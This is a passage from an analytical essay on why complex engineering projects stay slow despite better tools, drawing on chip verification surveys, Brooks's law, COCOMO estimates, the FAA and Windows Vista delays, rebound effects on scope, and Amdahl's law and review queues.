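Part of the fall may come from a change in who answers the survey. Until 2022 Siemens recruited participants from industry lists, including members of its own training site. Since 2024 it has used a company that supplies screened participants, and more of them seem to be responsible for whole systems, according to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. Such people may see failures that a specialist in one block would miss. But the change can't explain the drop from 32% to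 24%, which came before it, or the drop from 14.4% to 5%, which came after it. The 2024 figure is a somewhat unreliable baseline, because participants that year skipped some questions unusually often.

Sampling error is not a good explanation either. Five percent is 16 people, and chance alone would move the figure by only two or three percentage points in a random sample of 320.

The mix of projects matters more. Especially many respondents to the 2026 survey work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Many companies are also new to designing chips. In 2024 the decline was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy their chips, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Experienced chipmakers may therefore have declined less than the averages suggest,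 or not at all.

In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026), Foster argues that the nature of complexity has changed, but adds that the study does not establish that any single factor lowers first-silicon success. Chips do depend more on software than they used to. In 2026, 97% of the custom-chip projects had at least one embedded processor, up from 72% in 2016.

Siemens also sells verification tools and stands to profit from a verification crisis, which is a reason to be careful with its interpretation. It is less of a reason to doubt the trend, because Siemens has kept the wording of its recurring questions the same throughout.

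### Does a failed first chip mean a slower project?

The success rate can fall without the cycle time getting longer. Suppose one company verifies its design very thoroughly and tapes out after 20 months. Manufacture takes 4 months and testing takes 3, so the chip is ready for production after 27. A rival tapes out after 13 months, expecting to find faults. It has chips in month 17, spends 3 months testing them and correcting the design, waits 4 months for the new version and tests that for 3. Its chip is also ready after 27 months, but it counts as a failure in the survey.

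Some companies do work like the rival. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins and include them in the budget.

In the same article, Matt Graham of the toolmaker Cadence described companies that have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. Their engineers presumably have less time to check each chip, so more first versions fail, but an individual project need not take longer than before.

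Few published figures track the length of chip projects in months over several decades, so it is hard to tell whether they have slowed down. Foster's surveys measure how late projects ran against their own plans, not how long they took. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *SoC Market Forecasted to Grow to $250B by 2027* cites the market researcher Semico, which estimated that the silicon of a complex chip takes 12 to 16 months to design and said that design cycles had lengthened. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Average Design Cost for Advanced Performance Multicore SoCs to Reach $12.2M* (2023), Semico treats longer cycles and fewer designs that are right the first time as separate problems.

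Other estimates are higher. Tom's Hardware gives 18 to 24 months for designing a custom chip from scratch, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out for a high-performance one. These figures cover different chips and measure from different starting points, and none tracks the same kind of project over time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found that chip schedules stayed flat as complexity grew. So the evidence reasonably supports the claim that better tools failed to shorten chip projects, but support for the claim that projects now take longer is much weaker.

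### Can AI shorten the cycle?

AI is already common in verification, but mostly for parts of the process. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants use it beyond pilot projects, while only 9.0% call it broadly integrated across the verification flow. An engineer who writes tests with AI in an hour instead of a day may still wait for the same simulations and debug the failures by hand. The survey therefore provides little evidence of what AI could do if it ran most of the process.

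Toolmakers are now trying to sell that. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offer AI agents for chip design. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that these agents still depend on older tools. That dependence may be an advantage, because simulators and rule checkers can reject bad work automatically. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that the new platform has seven specialized agents and should be generally available by the end of 2026. A survey published in September could not have captured its effect.

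Shibo Chen, a senior architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, expects development cycles to shrink to a third of their present length. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen (2026) reports that teams can now often contain design problems within days, which used to take weeks or even a quarter. Chen predicts that many projects will take six to nine months. If that includes manufacturing, it would take three or four of those months even without a respin, leaving two to six for everything else. Chen says test-chip turnaround is starting to move from months toward days, but gives no examples. Chen also expects manufacturing capacity to become a constraint sooner as design speeds up.

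The best evidence so far comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, developed with Broadcom to run AI models. OpenAI says the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. In August, OpenAI said its models had explored possible implementations and shortened the loops of design, measurement and verification. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the time the models saved "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. The chip was good despite the short schedule. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who benchmarked it in OpenAI's labs, called it industry-leading, which is unusual for a company's first attempt.

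It is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI. Broadcom has long experience turning designs into silicon and, according to Tom's Hardware, reuses much of its own logic from one custom chip to the next. The chip also has a narrow purpose, much like the F-117. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how long the same team would have needed without its models.

The nine months also cover only part of the project. Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which would put tape-out around autumn 2025. OpenAI was testing the chip in June 2026 and planned to start using it for customers later that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). On those dates, the cycle time is about two and a half years, including roughly a year after tape-out.

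Sixteen months to tape-out is still fast for a new team, and AI probably helped. But if OpenAI's models had cut the nine months to three, with nothing else changed, the chip would have arrived only about a fifth sooner. AI may save more time by finding faults before tape-out, since each respin it prevents saves at least three months in the factory.

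## Why do large software programs take so long when programming gets easier?

Software developers never have to wait three months for a factory. Once a program works, they can copy it at almost no cost, and they can sometimes correct a fault on the day they find it. Their tools have also improved enormously since punched cards. Yet large software programs were behind schedule in the 1960s and still were forty years later.

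### Brooks and OS/360

Fred Brooks managed the design of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, in 1964 and 1965. More than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It was late, cost several times the estimate and did not perform well until several releases after the first. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) tried to explain why managing it had been so different from managing the hardware.

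Adding workers speeds up a job proportionally only if they can divide the work without talking to each other, as they can when picking cotton. In software, someone has to train each newcomer, and people whose parts connect have to keep each other informed. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 communication paths, which is 45 for 10 people and 1,225 for 50. If each pair needs half an hour a week, each person spends 4.5 hours a week coordinating in a team of 10, 24.5 hours in a team of 50, and the whole 40-hour week in a team of 81.

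This is a worst case, because managers divide the work so that most people deal with only a few others. A project comes closer to it when more parts of the design affect each other.

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks admitted that this was a gross oversimplification, and his own example is milder. Three people plan to finish a task in four months but spend two months on the first month's work, so nine person-months remain. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. The five could then do the remaining seven person-months in 1.4 months and finish 4.4 months after the start, compared with 5 for the original three. But they also have to divide the work again, discard some of what they had done and test for longer. Brooks judges that this extra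 work cancels the gain, so the project finishes no sooner than with three people.

His rule of thumb for scheduling gave a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing the components and a quarter to testing the whole system. On that schedule, a tool that made coding instantaneous would shorten a 24-month project to 20 months.

Brooks also estimated that a program costs three times as much if strangers will use and maintain it, because it needs more testing and documentation. It costs three times as much again if it has to work as part of a larger system. A program that must meet both requirements therefore costs nine times as much as one that a programmer gets running while working alone. These are one manager's estimates, but they help explain why people who have seen a quick prototype expect the product too soon.

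### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks's 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Accidental difficulty comes from the way people currently write programs, for example in a language that makes them track every piece of memory. Essential difficulty comes from the problem itself. Brooks named four sources of it, which ANU's *Introduction to Software Systems* lists as "complexity, conformity, changeability, and invisibility." A large program has many different parts that interact, and it must fit other systems and rules that its designers did not choose. Its users keep wanting changes, and no drawing can show the whole program.

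Better tools mostly remove accidental difficulty. If accidental difficulty accounts for half the effort, a perfect tool can only double productivity. For a tenfold gain, it would have to account for at least nine tenths. Brooks predicted that no single technology would bring a tenfold gain within ten years. According to Softpanorama, he concluded nine years later that he had been right. His forecast allowed for several smaller gains that multiply to ten, and we can't infer from its success how much of the effort is essential.

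### How far can a company compress a project?

Lawrence Putnam studied several hundred software projects in the 1970s to work out how much extra labor can shorten a schedule. In his equation, the effort needed for a program of a given size is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the time allowed. His *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate for an Application* works through the case of a program with about 98,000 statements. It would take 23.6 person-years of labor if the customer allowed two years, and 35.4 person-years on the shortest possible schedule, 1.81 years. Finishing about ten weeks sooner would therefore take 50% more labor. Putnam derived the shortest schedule from a limit, estimated from past projects, on how much a team can overlap its major tasks.

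The evidence for the fourth power is weak. Shape of Code's *Putnam’s software equation debunked* (2024) traces it to a line fitted to nine projects and finds no such pattern in 47 commercial projects that Ross Jeffery studied in 1987.

COCOMO II, a widely used estimating model calibrated on 161 projects, has a smaller penalty for shortening a schedule. In the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), finishing in 75% of the normal time takes 43% more effort, whereas Putnam's equation would more than triple the effort. The manual's scale stops at 75%, and in both models a manager can shorten a schedule only by a limited amount by adding effort.

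### How long should ten million lines of code take?

Tate used COCOMO II to estimate how long the software for a weapon should take. He assumed a project slightly harder than average, with an exponent of 1.1 for size and an effort multiplier of 1.5. With the model's standard constants, and size in thousands of lines, the formulas are:

Effort in person-months = 2.94 × 1.5 × size^1.1

Time in months = 3.67 × effort^0.318

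The second exponent is 0.28 + 0.2 × (1.1 − 0.91).

| Program | Effort (person-months) | Time (years) | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million lines | 8,800 | 5.5 | 133 |
| 1 million lines, half the effort | 4,400 | 4.4 | 83 |
| 10 million lines | 110,800 | 12.3 | 751 |
| 10 million lines, half the effort | 55,400 | 9.9 | 468 |

Halving the effort cuts the calendar time by only about 20%, whatever the size of the program. To halve the time, a company would have to cut the effort to about a ninth. In the manual's ratings, moving from a basic editor and debugger to the best integrated tools of 2000 cuts effort by a third, which shortens the schedule by about 12%.

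The time falls so little because the team also shrinks, from 133 people to 83 in the smaller program. If a company kept all 133, dividing the remaining work among them would give 33 months, but that is 62% of the normal time for that work, and the model only goes down to 75%. At that limit, the program would take 3.3 years and about 6,300 person-months, still less labor than before the tool arrived. So a company that cares more about speed than wages can cut the time by more than 20%, although it could also have paid to speed up the work without the tool.

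*Software Estimation Best Practices*, from QSM, the company Putnam founded, gives a similar rule based on more recent projects. Duration in months is about twice the cube root of effort in person-months, so halving the effort saves 21% of the time. Both rules come from comparing different projects, so they can't show directly what happens when one project gets a better tool.

Tate compared his curve with the cycle times of recent software-heavy defense programs. The curve behaved like a tight lower limit on those times, although he had not adjusted it to fit them. He calls the curve notional, and the result depends on its settings. With the exponent of 1.15 that the manual uses for an average large project, ten million lines would take 16 years instead of 12, and some of the real programs would probably have finished faster than the curve predicts. COCOMO II's estimates also exclude the time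 before the requirements are settled, so most defense programs should lie above the curve anyway.

OS/360 is another reason not to treat such a curve as a law of nature. The same formula gives about ten years for 5,000 person-years of labor, but IBM used that much labor in about four. Clerks, secretaries and machine operators did some of the work, but the formula still gives eight years for half as much labor. IBM seems to have worked faster by using a very large team, and its customers got a poor first release.

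Program size matters because it has grown so much. Tate reports that the amount of software in the most software-heavy defense programs rose at least a hundredfold in thirty years. In his model, that growth would multiply calendar time by five if productivity stayed the same. He attributes the growth to increases in computing power, which "enticed" designers to move more functions into software, as they did on the F-35. Two large civilian programs show how well that explanation applies outside defense.

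### The Advanced Automation System

In 1983 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to replace the computers, software and screens used by American air traffic controllers. It expected the new system to cost $2.5 billion and be complete in 1996, according to *Air Traffic Control*, GAO testimony to Congress (Mead, 1993). When the FAA gave IBM the main contract in July 1988, after a design competition that cost about $700 million, the estimate had risen to $4.8 billion and the completion date had moved to 1998.

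The new workstations were supposed to be ready at the first site in January 1994. GAO (1990) reported a 13-month delay, and by 1993 the expected delay had grown to about three years. In March 1994 an FAA task force expected a further 20 months of delay, which would have pushed the date to mid-1998. Later that year the FAA cancelled much of the program and scaled back the rest.

In *Advanced Automation System*, Li (1994), also testifying for GAO, blamed an overambitious plan, weak oversight and requirements that the FAA kept changing or failed to settle. For example, controllers worked from paper strips printed with each aircraft's route and altitude, and marked changes on them by hand, but the FAA could not decide what the electronic version should look like. SEBoK's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)* reports more than 500 changes to the workstation requirements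 in 1990 alone, which forced programmers to rewrite 150,000 lines of code.

Integration was also far behind. The contract required 210 workstations to run together under peak load, but in February 1993 IBM could run only 56, and only for short periods. The previous summer, the FAA and IBM had reported good progress because they had reached the last planned version of the software, but much of the code for the hardest functions was still unwritten.

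Better hardware helped make this plan conceivable. The FAA wanted high-resolution color displays and software that would let controllers grant more fuel-efficient routes. But it needed a new system anyway, because its equipment was wearing out and air traffic was growing. The most ambitious part of the plan, merging more than 230 control facilities into 23, was a decision about how to run the agency. The FAA largely abandoned the merger in 1993, and then needed an estimated $100 million more to redesign the component for airport approaches. Neither Mead nor Li lists programming tools among the causes of the delay.

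### Windows Vista

Microsoft released Windows XP in October 2001 and took more than five years to follow it with Vista. In August 2004, the company set a 2006 target for Vista and moved WinFS, a new storage system, out of the release (Microsoft, 2004). It finished Vista on November 8, 2006, for a launch the following January (Directions on Microsoft, 2006).

In *What Really Happened with Vista*, published on HackerNoon, Terry Crowley, who worked in Microsoft's Office organization at the time, describes what went wrong. Large teams were building new storage, graphics and networking layers in C#, a programming language that manages memory automatically. C# spares programmers a tedious job and prevents many security bugs, so in Brooks's terms it removes accidental difficulty.

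The teams wrote a huge amount of code, and the Windows group bragged about how many new programming interfaces it had added. Meanwhile, many of the core engineers were busy with urgent security work. When they returned, they found that none of the major new parts was close to ready. The new layers would also have slowed the old system they sat on top of. Jim Allchin, who ran the Windows business, removed the new layers from the release. According to Crowley, the team was then effectively starting over after three years.

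Here a better tool does seem to have encouraged Microsoft to expand the project's scope, which delayed it by years. But C# was only part of the reason. Microsoft's leaders also wanted to stop developers from writing for the web browser instead of for Windows, and Bill Gates had long wanted a universal storage system. Crowley is also not a neutral witness, because the Office group needed improvements to older parts of Windows, and the new project took resources away from them. And Microsoft had shipped Windows 95 about two years late, before C# existed.

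Faster hardware also encouraged teams to expand the scope of their programs. Many teams counted on processors to keep getting faster, but the gains in speed slowed around 2003. Vista needed at least 512 megabytes of memory, eight times what XP required at its release. These hardware demands explain Vista's slowness on many computers better than they explain its delay.

Code size explains little of Windows Vista's delay. *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008) reports that Vista had 46% more lines of code than XP, which would add only about 14% to the schedule in Tate's model. The connections between the parts may have mattered more. Philip Su, who had worked on Windows for five years, blamed confusing layers of management, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Developer Unloads On The Vista Process*. He also said the code was too complicated because of the dependencies between components,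 not the components themselves, in a passage reposted in *Every once in a while, Truth still pipes up in meetings* (Blazecock Pileon, 2006). MalwareTips' *What Really Happened with Vista* quotes Ben Fathi, a former Microsoft vice president, who recalled that every release needed many months of testing and that the company did not dare remove old features because existing applications relied on them.

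### Would AI agents face the same limits?

Some of these limits come from the way people work. In Brooks's example, training two newcomers takes a month of an experienced colleague's time. AI agents also have to learn how a project works, but hundreds of them can read the code at once without interrupting anyone. Hiring takes months, while a company with enough computing power can start a thousand agents in an afternoon. An agent that works around the clock can finish a sequence of tasks in about a quarter of the time a person with a 40-hour week would take, even if it works no faster per hour. QSM attributes the stability of its rule to how groups of people work together. If that is right, the cube root and the COCOMO II exponent may not hold for agents.

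The effect of AI agents on communication is harder to judge. Agents can exchange complete records quickly, but a thousand agents have as many possible pairs as a thousand people, and teams of agents also have coordination failures. A company might avoid the problem by using only a few very fast agents. Brooks imagined a team of ten people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and assumed that easier communication would make the team seven times as productive again. He calculated that this team would have needed ten years to build OS/360, which he thought was too slow. Ten agents, each ten times as productive as those people, would need one year, and the design would still come from a few minds, as Brooks wanted.

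Brooks argued that better tools cannot remove the essential difficulty of designing software, but the time this work takes is not fixed. His argument limits how much programmers can gain from tools that help them express a design they have already worked out. It applies much less strongly to an AI that designs the system itself, which might get through the essential work faster too.

Other delays would remain no matter how fast the developers worked. One of IBM's tests for the FAA required the software to run for 25 hours, and faster coding wouldn't shorten that. Vista changed how Windows communicates with graphics cards and other devices, so hardware makers had to rewrite their software, and much of it wasn't ready when Vista launched. Agents could help the hardware makers too. But the FAA would still have had to choose an electronic flight strip that its controllers could use safely, and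 if agents had written ten versions in a day, it would have had more versions to evaluate.

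## When are productivity gains spent on complexity instead of time?

If better tools let engineers do four times as much work in a year, their customer can order the same product and get it much sooner, or order a more demanding one and wait as long as before. Microsoft's first plan for Vista and the Pentagon's plan for the F-35 both leaned heavily toward the more demanding product.

Customers rarely make this choice all at once. Suppose a new radar mode would once have added six months to a fighter's development, and nobody thought it worth the wait. With tools four times as productive, it adds six weeks, so the Air Force asks for it. Each such request can be sensible on its own, but together they can use up all the time the tools saved.

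### The rebound effect

Energy use shows a similar pattern. A more efficient car makes each mile cheaper, so its owner drives more, and part of the expected fuel saving is lost. Economists call the lost share the rebound effect. If a new car needs half as much fuel per mile and its owner drives 20% farther, fuel use falls by 40% instead of 50%, a rebound of 20%. If the owner drives more than twice as far, fuel use rises, which economists call "backfire". William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this had happened with coal, because efficient steam engines made steam power so cheap that Britain burned more coal than before.

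Unlike the driver, buyers of military aircraft used their gains to get aircraft that each did more, but they got fewer of them. *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes*, a 2008 news report on a study by the research organization RAND, says that the Pentagon bought 193 fighters in 1975, a lean year, and 66 in 2005, when budgets were soaring. The F-16 of the 1970s had 15 subsystems, and software managed 40% of its functions, while the F-35 has 130, and software manages more than 90% of its functions.

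Driving twice as far takes twice the fuel, but doubling a product's scope usually more than doubles the engineering work, because each new part has to work with the parts already there. A smaller increase in demand is therefore enough to cancel the saving from better tools.

### A simple model

This model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real project. Tools multiply productivity by g, the customer multiplies the scope by k, and the work grows in proportion to scope to the power b. A team of the same size then takes k^b / g times as long as before. The table applies the model to a project that used to take ten years, with g = 4 and b = 1.2.

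| Scope | Work | Years needed | Change in time | Rebound | Scope delivered per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.0× | 2.5 | −75% | 0% | 4.0× |
| Doubled | 2.3× | 5.7 | −43% | 43% | 3.5× |
| Tripled | 3.7× | 9.3 | −7% | 91% | 3.2× |
| Quadrupled | 5.3× | 13.2 | +32% | 143% | 3.0× |

The project takes as long as before when k = g^(1/b), so fourfold productivity here allows only about a 3.2-fold increase in scope. With b = 1.1, the exponent Tate used for weapons software, scope can grow 3.5-fold in the same time, and quadrupling it adds 15% to the time instead of 32%.

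Which row applies depends on how much more scope customers ask for when productivity rises. If a 1% gain in productivity leads them to ask for e% more scope, the project takes longer whenever e is greater than 1/b. That threshold is 0.83 in the example and 1 for the driver.

A company can also hire more people. In COCOMO II, the estimating model behind Tate's calculation, the team grows with the work, so 32% more work would lengthen the schedule by only about 10%. But in the simple model, the tools speed up all the work equally. If testing takes as long as before, a smaller increase in scope will use up the time saved.

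The last column matters for judging how fast a field is advancing. The customer who quadruples the scope waits three years longer than before but gets three times as much scope per year of development, which is faster progress if the added scope is worth having.

### What made military aircraft more expensive?

Cost is the best-documented part of this story. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) attributes rising prices to both economy-driven and customer-driven factors. The economy-driven factors, such as the costs of labor, equipment and materials, are outside the armed services' control, while the customer-driven ones come from the performance the services ask for.

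Aircraft costs had grown by roughly 7 to 12% a year, about twice the rate of inflation, and economy-driven factors could not explain most of that growth. *Customers Blamed for Military Aircraft Sticker Shock* (Erwin, 2008) reports that RAND found labor costs had grown only slightly faster than inflation. Materials and equipment costs had risen roughly in line with inflation, except for specialty metals and aircraft electronics. RAND concluded that complexity had raised costs, "often at rates far exceeding those of inflation."

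According to *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes*, better design tools helped buyers demand more performance from more complex airframes, which is the scope response. But the article gives equal weight to electronic warfare systems and more powerful engines. RAND also cites regulations that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health. The government could change those regulations, but the managers of a single aircraft program have to follow them.

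*Defence investment cost escalation*, from Norway's defense research institute, FFI, estimates a similar split. The unit cost of fighters rose 7.0% a year, or 3.9% after controlling for the number produced and for characteristics such as range, weight and speed. Over thirty years, 7.0% a year multiplies a price by 7.6, and 3.9% multiplies it by 3.2. For transport aircraft, the controls lowered the rate from 7.4% to 3.1%. These variables therefore account for a large part of the increase, though one of them, the number produced, is not scope. The remainder may also include scope, because range and weight reveal little about a fighter's software.

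A rival view is that aircraft prices rise more because of the passage of time than because of changes in the aircraft's technical parameters. Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official, calculated in 1979 that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every twenty years since 1910. He joked that at that rate, the whole defense budget would buy a single aircraft in 2054. Eskew examined Augustine's view in *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length*. The two explanations are hard to separate because nearly every new generation of fighters was also more complex than the one before. FFI's figures are consistent with either explanation.

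Organization also affects cost. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how NASA entered the performance of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket into its standard cost model. The model predicted that a typical NASA program would have spent $3.98 billion developing the rocket. SpaceX had spent about $400 million, including the cost of a smaller predecessor. Both figures are for the same rocket, so scope can't explain the tenfold difference. Some of the difference may be error in the model, but a customer who attributes every high cost to ambitious requirements will miss savings like these.

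### Does more scope take more time?

Prices are only indirect evidence of how long programs take. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Equipment Cost Inflation in Europe* observes that delays have typically accompanied cost growth, and that they are partly another form of it. But governments also delay programs while they look for extra money, so an expensive aircraft can be late even when the engineering is on schedule.

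The link to complexity is more direct in testing. Fox, Boito and colleagues (2004), in *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons*, studied whether more simulation and combined tests had made testing more efficient. They found that the time and cost of testing had risen largely in step with the complexity of the systems. Any savings from simulation were too small to offset the additional things to test.

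Tate's finding that programs with more requirements took longer comes from counting the performance requirements listed for each major program in a Pentagon database. When defense budgets were growing, the relationship between that count and cycle time was highly statistically significant (p = 0.0002). If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a pattern at least that strong about once in 5,000 tries. When budgets were shrinking, he found no relationship.

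Tate tentatively suggests that programs drop requirements when money is tight. But this would probably erase the link between longer requirement lists and longer schedules only if programs dropped requirements unevenly or left the dropped ones in the database. If every program cut its list by a third and finished sooner, those with longer lists would still take longer. Alternatively, funding cuts may delay simple and complex programs alike and hide the effect of scope.

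The count correlates only weakly with a program's real complexity, so Tate suggests that it may reflect bureaucratic more than technical complexity. He also counted the critical new technologies in each program, which is closer to a measure of technical difficulty. That number rose with cycle time too, but he had data on too few programs to rule out chance. These findings support the part of the model in which more scope takes more time, but they don't show that better tools caused the requirements to multiply, or how strongly customers respond to better tools.

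If buyers first decide how long they will wait and then ask for as much as fits, scope grows by the break-even factor and the wait stays the same. That would produce the flat median of about eight years that Tate found. Planners often do start with the date, but according to Tate they pay little attention to whether the program's content fits it. The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle program had a delivery date for its first production vehicle before anyone had chosen a design concept. Planners who set dates this way can easily ask for more than the break-even amount.

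### Airliners

Airlines do not follow the Pentagon's purchasing rules, yet their aircraft have also become slower to develop. Leeham News, an aviation site, reported in February 2026 that the time from an airliner's launch to its entry into service has doubled. AirInsight measured from the first order instead and found that the time rose from under four years in the 1950s through the 1980s to an average of more than six in the 2000s. Its comparison runs from the Boeing 707, designed on paper, to the Airbus A350, designed on computers.

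Sales practices could explain part of AirInsight's increase. If manufacturers now take their first orders earlier in the design process, the wait gets longer even though the engineers work just as fast.

The added scope is also harder to see than in a fighter, because an airliner still carries passengers from one airport to another. Some of it is probably lower fuel consumption and quieter engines, which airlines want, and some is proof that the aircraft is safe. Leeham's series on faster development went step by step through the certification requirements for a 200-seat airliner. An airline can't waive these requirements to get its aircraft sooner, because regulators, acting for the passengers, have made that choice. We can't tell from the doubling alone how much fuel efficiency, quieter engines and safety proof each added, or how much is inefficiency.

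### Asking for less

When a project takes longer because its scope has grown, the customer can shorten it by asking for less. In the model, halving the scope cuts the work by 56%, no matter how good the tools are. Tate recommends this for some weapons and argues that the Pentagon could get useful systems soon enough if it accepted less capability at first.

Whether productivity gains should be spent on complexity depends on how much harm the delay does. Tate gives the example of a truck for peacetime use, which is unlikely to become obsolete during development, so a buyer loses little by waiting for a better one. A device that protects aircraft from a particular enemy missile is more urgent, because the enemy may have retired that missile by the time a perfect device is ready. Pilots would also fly without protection in the meantime, so a partial solution now is more useful than a perfect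 one in ten years.

A modest first version has drawbacks too. Tate warns that a system with very limited requirements may keep its advantage only briefly, and that the buyer will then need a more rounded successor. Some of the work the buyer avoided then has to be done in the second project. But users have a system in the meantime, and using it may show that they never needed some of the features on the original list.

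Buyers also find it hard to keep their requirements modest. The Air Force began one drone program with a target price of $3 million per aircraft. Frank Kendall, as Secretary of the Air Force, later estimated that its successor, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, would cost $25–30 million each. The price had risen about tenfold in eight years for a line of aircraft meant to be cheap. CSIS worries that the Pentagon is again chasing performance regardless of cost and schedule. The newer drone would still cost about a tenth of what a new crewed fighter was once expected to cost, so the Air Force has kept part of the saving.

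### When does competition remove the choice?

Buyers can accept less capable equipment only if it is still worth having. The UK government's *Evidence Summary The Drivers of Defence Cost Inflation* treats military equipment as a good for which being at the cutting edge matters. A fighter slightly worse than the enemy's may lose most of its battles, although a slightly worse truck can still carry supplies. Tate notes that the United States also relies on better equipment to make up for smaller numbers, which makes it harder for American commanders to accept a less capable aircraft.

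Suppose two rival air forces can use the tools in the table. If both double the scope of their next fighter, each will have its aircraft in 5.7 years. If one quadruples the scope, it will eventually have the better aircraft, so the other may feel it has to do the same. Both then wait 13.2 years, and neither gains an advantage. Each would have preferred the smaller project if it could have trusted the other to choose it too.

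But the more ambitious air force also takes a risk, because its rival would have a new fighter for seven and a half years before it did. Competition pushes toward greater scope when the decisive contest comes late, or when the modest product would be useless against the ambitious one. It can push just as hard toward speed if the contest could come at any time.

Competition with rivals doesn't fully explain why American fighters became more complex. When RAND studied the problem in 2008, no other country had fighters equal to America's, yet manufacturers kept pushing for more capability. Buyers seem to have wanted a wider lead or feared losing the one they had.

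Commercial markets can enforce a minimum scope in the same way. A chip company may be unable to sell a processor half as fast as its competitor's, however early it ships. But if the company spends two extra years adding features, customers may have bought the competitor's chip by then. AI companies face both pressures, since many of their customers can quickly switch to a better model.

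## How can speeding up one step delay the whole?

Better tools slow a project in the strict sense only if speeding up one step delays the product while its scope stays the same. A project that takes longer because the customer asked for more does not count. With scope fixed, speeding up one step usually makes the product arrive sooner, though often by less than people hoped. It arrives later only if the faster step holds up other steps or creates extra work for them.

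### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s, some computer designers wanted to speed up calculations by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that this would help less than they expected. About 40% of executed instructions went to managing data, and that work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. Programmers might halve that work but were unlikely to cut it to a third. Even with that reduction, and even if everything else took no time, a computer would run only five to seven times as fast.

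Amdahl's paper has no equations, but engineers now write the argument as Amdahl's law:

Speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that a step took, and s is how many times faster that step has become. If a step takes 30% of the time and a new tool makes it ten times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times as fast. Making the step another ten times faster raises this only to 1.42, and speeding up that step further can't raise it above 1 / 0.7 = 1.43.

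For a project, p has to be a share of calendar time, not of effort. In the earlier example of a trainer aircraft, design took two thirds of the labor but only one seventh of the calendar time, so p is one seventh.

The law also assumes that the job stays the same size. Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out, in a 2007 note printed with Amdahl's paper, that the sequential share can become negligible on larger problems. This helps a weather forecaster who wants a more detailed map, but the sequential steps still limit how much sooner the same map can be ready.

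These gains are small, but the formula gives a speed-up greater than 1 whenever s is greater than 1. Amdahl called the effort put into parallel processing "wasted" unless sequential processing improved nearly as much, but wasted effort does not make the computer slower. The law assumes that the other steps take the same time as before, so if a project takes longer after one step gets faster, the cause must be something the law leaves out.

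### Waiting for review

One thing it leaves out is waiting. Suppose engineers send changes to a team of reviewers who can check 10 a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average delay, including the review itself, is:

Average delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If 8 changes arrive per day, each takes half a day on average. At 9.5 per day, each takes two days, and at 9.9, ten days. If 10 or more arrive per day, the queue grows without limit.

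The delay rises so steeply because reviewers cannot use the idle time from a quiet morning to check the changes that arrive in a busy afternoon, so a backlog forms. Reviewers with a fifth of their time to spare soon clear it, but those with only a twentieth to spare are often still clearing it when the next busy afternoon comes.

The model assumes that changes arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. It treats the reviewers as a single team that checks one change at a time. It also assumes that engineers keep sending changes no matter how long the queue gets, though real engineers would probably notice a ten-day queue and do something about it. The results are long-run averages, which a short project may never reach.

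Even a long queue doesn't necessarily delay the whole project. Suppose a program needs 1,000 changes and reviewers can check up to 10 a day. If engineers write 8 a day, the work takes about 125 working days. With a new tool, they write 16 a day and finish writing in about 63 days. The reviewers now always have work, so they check 10 a day and finish after 100 days. The last change waits more than seven weeks for its review, but the program is ready five weeks sooner than without the tool.

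The review queue does cause a delay when changes depend on each other. Suppose a feature needs 20 changes, and engineers can start each one only after reviewers approve the one before. If writing a change takes a day and review takes half a day, the feature takes 30 working days. Now suppose a tool cuts writing time to 0.84 days for every engineer, so the number of changes arriving for review rises from 8 a day to 9.5. Review then takes two days, and the feature takes 57 days. If the product cannot ship without that feature, the tool delays it by more than five weeks, even though everyone writes changes about 19% faster.

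### Five hours of work in a week and a half

*Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1999) examines such queues in the development of a new vehicle's climate control system. An engineering change order is a formal request to change a part, drawing or piece of software that engineers have already released. These changes can take up a third to a half of a project's engineering capacity. At this company, a change order took weeks or months to complete, and sometimes more than a year, although the work itself typically took no more than two weeks.

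To explain the gap, Loch and Terwiesch simulated a simplified model of the process, with 20 changes arriving per week.

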